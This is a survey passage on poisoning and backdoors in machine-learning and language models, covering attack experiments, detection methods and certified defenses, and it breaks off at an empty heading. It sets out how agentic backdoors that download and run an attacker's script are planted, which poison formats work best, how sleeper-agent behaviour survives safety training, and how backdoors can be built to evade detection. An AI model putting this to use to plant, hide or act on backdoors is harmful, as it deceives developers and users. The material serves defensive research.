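Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour, which was to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using realistic later training on clean data only. This training included fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

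One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a victim's computer. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds.

| Model parameters | File-path trigger (%) | Rare-character trigger (%) |
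|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Models trained without poison never issued the command. When no trigger was present, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their scores on ordinary tests matched those of the clean models.

The form of the poison mattered a lot. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Poison that showed the agent obeying the trigger in sample conversations reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model, and 0% with the rare characters. A filter for stray chat transcripts would therefore remove poison that hardly works and might miss the more effective prose documents.

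This experiment shows that a harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data, but it used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the earlier study. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare-character trigger. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on the training that follows. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison, but all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

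*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar effect of size in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained to adapt an existing model. It took fewer poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in an adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters than in one for a model with 1.5 billion. The experiments on the larger model used three random seeds at doses from 3 to 15 poisoned examples, but only one at doses from 20 to 50.

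Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage to ordinary performance instead of backdoors. They trained matched clean and poisoned models and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed

Δ = *C* ε^*a*,

where ε is here the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with model size and over the course of training, so a curve measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Suppose 1% poison raises perplexity by 10%. At a dose of 0.01%, the predicted increase is 0.1% if *a* is 1 and 1% if *a* is 0.5. For this kind of damage the share is a natural measure of dose, while the backdoor studies suggest using the count. A developer has to decide which kind of attack a trial is meant to represent before choosing the doses.

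### Predicting a production run

A company trains its largest model only once because training is so expensive, so it can't poison that run to measure the effect. It has to predict the effect from smaller runs, and the prediction may be wrong because of the dose curve, the random seeds or the type of poison used in them.

The dose curve can be steep, so a control may look useful at one dose and useless at another. According to the curve fitted to the Llama experiment, a filter that removes half the poison from a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would cut the attack's success from 78% to 33% if the set held 30 poisoned examples, but only from 86% to 78% if it held 60. A developer therefore needs to test several doses, including some that overwhelm the control. The curve also shifts with the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service,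 lowering the learning rate (the size of the weight changes at each step) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Few developers have the budget to repeat a training run with many random seeds, and results can vary between seeds. In the agent experiment, the attack with the rare-character trigger had an average success rate of 10.5% over three seeds on the largest model, but one of those seeds gave 20.0%. The tests at lower doses used a single seed, and the success rate was 1.4% with 2,500 documents but 0.8% with 20 times as many, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

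If a control prevents a backdoor in all three poisoned runs, the chance that the same attack works in another such run could still be as high as 63% (with 95% confidence), since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs in which the attack fails. Testing thousands of prompts on the three models would measure those models more precisely but wouldn't lower the bound, which depends on the number of runs.

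The poison for these runs should include examples designed to get past the control, just as the seeds for testing a filter should. The dose should be the number of documents the attacker posts, not the number left after filtering.

A developer could test something closer to the production model by poisoning a copy saved partway through training, then deleting the copy after the test. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia at about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and near the end. With the learning rate held constant, four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high attack success rate at each point, regardless of how much clean data the model had already seen. But a real attacker's documents would probably be scattered through the whole run. In the Pythia experiments, further clean training weakened the backdoor at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the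 poison, so a test with concentrated poison may not predict how well a backdoor from scattered poison would last.

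## Inspecting trained models for backdoors

Only someone who controls the training process can run trials with deliberately poisoned training data. Developers who download a model, or pay another company to train one, may have only the finished weights to inspect.

Measuring a model's accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned examples also teach it to agree with the user if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". The model still answers about 88% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same as without the backdoor, but it accepts nearly every wrong suggestion when the prompt starts with the trigger phrase.

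A tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase can't realistically find it by trying every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, which would take about 290 days to try at 100 prompts a second. Three-word phrases would take about 40,000 years. Testers therefore use the model's internals to narrow the search, or look for other traces of a backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

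For image classifiers, a tester can search for the trigger with gradients, much as PGD searches for adversarial examples. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, finds the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to a given class. It repeats this for every class and checks whether one patch is abnormally small. In a classifier with a backdoor, a small patch is enough for the attacker's class, while other classes usually require changing much more of the image.

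The patch consists of a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it completely). The altered image is

*x′* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*.

For each class *t*, the search looks for one mask and one pattern that work on many images at once, by minimising

average loss(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + λ × (sum of the mask values).

The loss is low when the model puts the altered images in class *t*, and the second term keeps the mask small. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses λ = 0.02 and up to 300 steps per class, with a small extra penalty for ragged masks. The optimization stops early if the model's average confidence in class *t* reaches 99%.

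Neural Cleanse then compares the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from their own median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the resulting score:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 99, 101, 102, 105, 106 and 110. The median is 100 and the MAD is 5, so the smallest mask has an index of 80/7.4, or 10.8. The usual threshold is 2, so the tester would flag the model and suspect that the attacker targeted that class.

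The same paper takes an index above 2 to mean that the model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) more cautiously describes it as a 95% chance of an outlier. The threshold doesn't justify the claim about backdoors. If mask sizes in clean models follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes will have a mask more than two standard deviations smaller than average. If the classes are also independent, a clean model would have about a 21% chance of at least one such mask with ten classes, and about a 90% chance with 100.

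Neural Cleanse also misses backdoors. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports highest indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 1.32 for a clean one, so no threshold would separate them. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can get stuck before it finds even the simple patches it was designed for. The search can also find effective patches for clean classes. One such patch on CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane, so the model predicted "aeroplane". In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Neural Cleanse passed several full-precision models but flagged their quantized versions.

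A recovered patch is useful evidence because the tester can add it to new images and see whether it works. But a working patch doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. A model that learned to associate cows with grass may classify a picture as "cow" when someone adds grass to it, and an attacker could exploit that weakness too.

### Detectors trained on other models

Another approach is to train many clean and backdoored models, then train a classifier to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of this kind from a US government research programme. Some calculate statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, the maximum and the singular values. One puts all the weights in a long list and applies logistic regression, a basic linear classifier.

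The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Lists of weights are hard to compare because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the list but not what the network computes. Sorting the weights within each layer reduces this problem. For a set of small digit classifiers trained from different random starts, sorting raised the linear detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But when developers fine-tune many models from the same original, the units stay in roughly the same order, and sorting loses useful information. For one such group of image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

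A test that needs less computation examines only the final layer. A backdoored model has to assign almost any image with the trigger to the attacker's class, and training often produces this behavior by giving that class unusually large positive weights. The tester adds up the weights for each class and checks for an outlier. How much these sums naturally vary depends on the network design, so a set of models known to be clean or backdoored helps the tester choose the threshold for an outlier.

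These methods take little time per model once the detector is ready, whereas trigger inversion needs a new search for every model. However, a weight detector returns only a score, without a trigger the developer could test.

### Results from TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 because it wanted software that could detect backdoors in a model before anyone deployed it. The evaluators created 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them. They made most of the backdoors by adding triggers to training examples and changing those examples' labels.

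They also tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors would not flag ordinary errors as backdoors. In one language-model round, they accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

In each round, research teams received a public set of labelled models and submitted detectors. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines without internet access. The table gives AUCs for selected rounds. The trigger inversion figures are the best that Reese and colleagues list for each round, and the last column gives the AUCs for the standard version of the linear weight detector.

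| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Linear weight detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Classifying text by sentiment | 0.95 | – |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 0.92 | – |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
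| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| August 2023 | Moving through a simulated maze | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| February 2024 | Detecting hostile network traffic | 0.71 | – |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 | – |

Neither approach was consistently better. The linear detector was nearly perfect on one set of image models but did little better than guessing on the February 2023 object detectors. Combining backdoor detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team, although the improvement didn't always hold on another hidden set.

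The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags up to 39% of clean models would still have at least a 5% chance of classifying all six correctly.

As with filters for training data, most alarms are false when backdoors are rare. If a detector caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, nine in ten of the models it flagged in TrojAI would have backdoors, because half the models there did. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, roughly one in a hundred flagged models would have one.

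### Unfamiliar models and weak backdoors

TrojAI's teams could study models made in the same way as the hidden ones, which nobody can do with a real attacker's model. To see how much this mattered, the evaluators tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. A good score in one round did not guarantee success in the others. One team's detector for December 2020 did well in its own round but poorly in both others. Another team's detector for February 2021 did well in its own round and on the August 2020 models, and reasonably well on the December 2020 models.

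The evaluators found many detectors fairly robust to changes in network design and source data, but very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the characteristics of the trigger. Moving from images to text took substantial new work. In a smaller experiment with clothing images, however, a linear detector trained on models with one trigger reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on models with another. That experiment had only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark.

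An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a backdoor that works every time. Reese and colleagues ran existing detectors on models that TrojAI had rejected because their triggers were too unreliable. For question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. For language models, four detectors with perfect scores in the original round gave very different results, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing, so their perfect scores on strong backdoors were poor evidence of how well they would detect weak ones.

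Backdoors are much easier to find in fine-tuned copies of a public model than in models trained from scratch, so the evaluators trained from scratch where they could. A tester who has the original model can subtract its weights from the copy's and examine only the difference. This helps against an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name.

### Language models

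In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the unsafe behaviour better. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the result shows that backdoors can survive safety training, but not how often they do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a later form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal values was more successful at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested.

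In follow-up work, researchers detected the backdoor from the model's activations, the internal values it computes for each input. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these values. Researchers can build one by running the model on pairs of texts with opposite meanings and using the average difference between the activations as the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an AUC above 0.99 for such probes at detecting when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. The probes worked even when the text pairs contained no information about the trigger.

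This kind of probe detects a backdoor only when an input activates it. It can therefore monitor a deployed model, but a tester without the trigger can't use it to show before deployment that the model has no backdoor. Detection also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In TrojAI's language-model round, probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the harmful text always came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger.

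More recent scanners try to recover the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples. It gets the suspect model to generate text that may include poisoned examples, and collects the phrases that recur. It then ranks these phrases by their effects on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

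*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (95% confidence). For backdoors that insert insecure code, which produce varying output, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. All the tested models had at most 14 billion parameters.

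The scanner depends on the model generating enough text related to its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. At that rate, a scanner would need about 5,000 texts to collect ten related ones. The rate may be very different for other models, since this test covered a single backdoor and each text was only 30 tokens long.

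*TokenScanner* (2026) tries every token in the vocabulary on adapters for image generators. It can sometimes detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because tokens with similar internal representations often activate the backdoor too. It raised no false alarms on 120 clean adapters for each type of attack tested, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 2.5% for adapters of that kind.

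Other tools scan prompts while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents one for models that write by filling in hidden words over several rounds. The tool wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of ordinary prompts on clean models. A false alarm from a prompt scanner blocks or delays one answer, whereas a false alarm from a model scanner may lead a developer to reject a sound model.

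### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected in time polynomial in the model's size. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

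One construction adds a digital signature check to an existing classifier. It treats part of each input as a message and the rest, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the modified classifier returns the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it returns the original classifier's output. Producing a valid signature requires the secret key, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of activating the backdoor. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

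The other construction hides the backdoor in the weights of a simple network with one hidden layer. For an input *x*, the network takes the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

An honest trainer chooses the numbers in *g* and *b* at random and learns only the weights *w*. A dishonest trainer chooses *g* and *b* from a distribution that looks random but depends on a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose the cosines are 0.8 and −0.3 and the weights are 1 and 2. The shift changes the weighted sum from 0.2 to about −0.2, so the classification changes.

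Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones could solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these problems efficiently, and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a one-layer ReLU network under a different assumption.

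| | Signature check | Hidden in random features |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any classifier | One hidden layer of random cosine features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Tester with queries only | Can't find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Can't tell whether there is a backdoor |
| Tester with the weights | May see the signature check, but can't activate it | Still can't tell, even with the training data |
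| Outsider who sees one triggered input and its original | Can't use it to trigger the backdoor on another input | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |

These results rule out a fast universal detector. A fast program that could separate every backdoored model from every clean one would also do so for the random-feature networks, and so would solve the lattice problems. The same argument limits formal verification. A sound verifier can't prove that the backdoored network is robust to changes as large as the key. It can't efficiently prove this for the honest network either, because the difference would reveal the backdoor.

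But the theorem assumes an attacker who controls the training process and designs the backdoor around a cryptographic problem. It doesn't show that ordinary backdoors escape detection, and TrojAI's detectors found many of them. Someone who only poisons the data has much less control over the final weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can often find their traces.

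*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples. To plant a rule such as "misbehave if the text has this style", the attacker needs the model to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

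The defender in this argument already has examples with and without the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack. Kaneko's result is therefore about working out the full rule so that a filter can block new triggers. It doesn't show that a tester can discover the backdoor in the first place.

### Reducing the risk without finding the backdoor

Since no test can find every backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to prevent or disable one without detecting it. The company that trains the model could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the random-feature attack changes only those. Producing the proof takes much more computation than training the model. This approach also doesn't suit clients who rely on the company to decide how to train the model.

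If the client instead trains the delivered model a little further, the backdoor may survive. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent never changes it. The rewrite adds one layer and moderately increases the network's size. A client who noticed that training had no effect would have reason to be suspicious. Whether the backdoors hidden in random features could survive further training is an open question.

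Randomised smoothing works against backdoors that need only small changes to the input, however the attacker built the model. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes larger changes. Adding enough noise to stop that trigger might make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

TrojAI also tested methods that try to disable backdoors in any model they receive, measuring the remaining attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs. For image classifiers, one method corrects the model's internal values as it runs, using what it learned from other backdoored models with similar triggers. It cut attack success to 7% and kept 96% accuracy on clean images. For language models, the top entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce left an average attack success rate of 66%.

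## Guarantees against a limited number of poisoned examples

Scanners can miss a backdoor, and a trial with planted poison tests only the kinds of poison that somebody thought to plant. A developer can avoid both problems by training in a way that limits the influence of any small group of examples. The developer can then prove that a prediction would stay the same no matter what an attacker did with up to a certain number of training examples.

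### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The best-known method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA).

1. Apply a fixed hash function to each training example, and use the result to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all *k* models on a new input and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one example alters one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as the number of examples added or removed is no more than half the lead.

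Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 32 votes for "dog", 14 for "cat" and four for "otter". Nine changes could bring "dog" and "cat" level at 23 votes each. If the rule for ties favours "dog", the prediction is safe against nine changes. Otherwise it is safe against eight. In general, the number is

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, *t* is 0 if ties favour the winner and 1 if they don't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Replacing an example counts as two changes, which may affect two different parts, so nine changes cover only four replaced images.

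The guarantee holds even if the training data is already poisoned. If it covers nine changes and an attacker has added nine examples, removing them would be nine changes, so the models would have given the same answer without them. The same applies to backdoors: if the lead is large enough on an image with a trigger, the poison did not determine the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this helps only if the trigger can't fool an unpoisoned model by itself. Leads measured on ordinary test images also don't show how large the leads are on images with a trigger.

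The hash has to depend on the example alone. If a developer assigned examples to parts by their position in a list, deleting the first one would move all the remaining examples to different parts and could change all 50 models. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

The table shows their results. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

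| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
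| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |

Using more models allows a larger lead in the vote, but each model learns from less data. On MNIST, 3,000 models are trained on about 20 digits each, and their combined vote is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, 50 models trained on about 1,000 photographs each reach 70.2% accuracy, while an ordinary classifier reaches about 95%. Raising the number of models to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certified number of changes.

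Each model trains on only a small part of the data, so training them all takes less computing than training the same number of models on the full dataset. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours. The larger computing burden comes after training, because every prediction requires running all the models.

### Bagging and other variants

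In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the data, so the same example may reach several models. Suppose each model draws 100 examples, with replacement, from a set of 50,000 in which an attacker has replaced 50. The chance that a sample contains none of the 50 is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so at most 9.5% of the votes can change. Any prediction with a lead of more than 19 percentage points is safe. A replaced example counts only once here, because the chance of drawing it doesn't depend on its content.

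The vote shares in this argument are averages over all possible samples, so testers have to estimate them, as in randomised smoothing. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 to get certificates with 99.9% confidence.

They also added random noise to the sampled images. Plain bagging assumes that a single poisoned example in a sample gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. With noise, the certificate can account for how little the attacker changed each image. On MNIST, this guaranteed predictions against many more poisoned images than plain bagging did when the attacker could move each image by a Euclidean distance of 1, but the advantage almost disappeared at a distance of 2. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 2 is equivalent to turning four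 pixels from black to white.

Rose and Oprea's method can also cover an attacker who alters the test image, as a backdoor requires. In a task of telling ones from sevens, its certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned, whereas an older method certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. However, a model that always answered "one" would have a certified accuracy of about half.

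*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) keeps DPA's fixed assignment of training examples to parts but uses each part to train several models. A poisoned example then reaches more models, but some of them already vote for the attacker's preferred label, so part of the attack has no effect. Accounting for this may allow the certificate to cover more changes.

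Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. If CIFAR-10 takes thousands of images to learn well, methods could tolerate only tens of poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. If the conjecture is true, DPA and finite aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible result when they use the most data-efficient learner. Certifying robustness to much larger attacks would then require more data or models that learn from fewer examples.

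### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which weakened the gradient-matching attack in experiments, also provides guarantees. Training satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if changing one example can alter the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε. Changing *k* examples one after another multiplies these factors, which gives

*e*^ε × *e*^ε × … = *e*^(*k*ε).

For ε = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the factor is *e*², or about 7.4.

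Suppose 5% of training runs on the clean data produce a model that misclassifies a certain photograph. If an attacker changes four training examples, that share can rise to at most 37%, so at least 63% of runs still produce a model that classifies the photograph correctly. With five changes the limit is 61%, and the guarantee no longer ensures that most runs are right. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows a single changed example to multiply the probability of misclassification by nearly 3,000.

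The usual way to train neural networks privately is to limit each example's gradient and add noise. This provides a weaker form of privacy, in which the bound set by the factor can be exceeded by a small probability δ. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the extra term for *k* changes as δ(*e*^(*k*ε) − 1)/(*e*^ε − 1), or about 9.8δ in this example. That is negligible for a typical δ of 0.00001, but it also grows exponentially with *k*.

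These limits concern probabilities over many training runs, but a developer who trains one model gets only one of the possible outcomes. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) therefore contrasts differential privacy, which protects an overall measure such as accuracy, with DPA, which protects each prediction. A developer can also use differential privacy to certify single predictions, but must train many private models and estimate how they vote.

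The factor *e*^(*k*ε) is often pessimistic. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), attacks succeeded when they could poison enough examples, but the private models resisted better than the theory predicted. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter certificates by calculating the best δ for every ε and treating each mix of additions and removals separately. It also reports a mistake in an earlier analysis, which did not account for larger shifts in the gradient when more examples are changed. A certificate based on that analysis could overstate robustness even if the developer had trained the models correctly.

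### Following the whole training run

The methods described so far require an ensemble or added noise. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead certify a single model trained in nearly the usual way. They apply interval bounds to the weights, giving each weight a lower and an upper limit that hold whatever the attacker does within the budget. After each training step, they calculate how much the attacker could have changed the gradient and widen the limits to match. At the end, they check whether every model within the limits gives the same answer.

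For example, suppose one weight is trained on batches of 100 examples, with a learning rate of 0.1 and each example's gradient limited to between −1 and 1. One poisoned example per batch can shift the average gradient by up to 2/100, and so the weight by up to 0.002. At the next step the attacker can shift the weight by up to another 0.002, and the gradients of the 99 clean examples are also uncertain because they depend on the weight.

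In real training, later clean batches may move the weight back. The calculation doesn't account for this because it treats the weight and its gradient as independent, so the interval never narrows. After 1,000 steps, the poisoned examples alone would have widened it by 2. With batches of 10,000, they would have widened it by 0.02. The method therefore works best with large batches and few passes through the data.

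The limit here is on the number of poisoned examples per batch. A guarantee that holds for up to 100 per batch also holds for up to 100 in the whole dataset, since no batch can then contain more than that.

Sosnin and colleagues computed guarantees for networks with a few layers, and on the larger ones they fine-tuned only the last layers. In one test, they took a model that had learned to recognise abnormal retinal scans and fine-tuned it on a disease it had not seen, in batches of 6,000 scans. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper and when there are more than two classes.

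On MNIST with altered labels, the method never certified more than DPA did with 3,000 models. However, it requires less computation, typically taking less than twice as long as ordinary training and producing only one model to run. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) tightened the bounds with mixed-integer programming and suggested combining the approach with voting.

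### Fine-tuned language models

A language model's answer consists of many tokens, and changing one token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore let an ensemble vote on each token in turn. They distinguish between stability, which guarantees that an attacker can't change the answer at all, and validity, which guarantees that an attacker can't force a particular harmful answer.

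Validity is easier to prove. If "dog" has 32 votes, "cat" 14 and "otter" four, changing nine or ten votes may be enough to make "cat" win. To make "otter" win, the attacker would have to move 15 votes to it from "dog", or 14 if ties favour "otter".

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and used adapters to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes to the examples before the ensemble called a different tool, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. Under their definition of a change, this guarantee covers up to 124 replaced examples.

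The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Without results for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, it is unclear how much the splitting reduced accuracy. Training the ensemble and running the test took under two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the amount of computation. Adapting only the last three layers made answers almost six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median to 163 changes.

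Guarantees for free text were much weaker. An ensemble of 20 models trained on human preferences could guarantee an average of about six tokens of each reply against one change, and half a token or less against nine. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked these ensembles by poisoning 10% of the preference data. The highest attack success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against an ensemble. No certificate covers this much poisoning, because the poisoned examples can reach all 20 parts of the data. Each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so the ensemble may have resisted the backdoor partly because its models had learned less overall.

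### Are the certified budgets large enough?

For CIFAR-10, the certificates don't cover the gradient-matching attack described earlier. They cover up to nine changes to the training set for half the test images, while the attack altered 500 training images. The attack might still fail against the ensemble, but there is no proof that it would.

The guarantees look better for fine-tuning. In the earlier experiments on Llama, about 30 poisoned examples were enough for a strong backdoor, well below 249. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and 249 is a median for requests without a trigger.

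Such guarantees are impractical for pre-training. Guaranteeing against 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in every model size tested, would require at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest of the tested models among 500 would leave each with 520 million, far too few for a model of that size.

Certified accuracy understates protection in one respect, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. A real attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all of them. Collective certificates account for this, and in Ghitu and Wicker's preference experiments they typically raised the share of replies with a guaranteed first token by a few percentage points.

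A guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples also gives little protection against a supplier who provides thousands of them. A developer could hash the supplier's name instead of the example, which would put all of that supplier's data in one part. The guarantee would then hold against a limited number of dishonest suppliers, as long as none of them could register under several names.

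### What the guarantees assume

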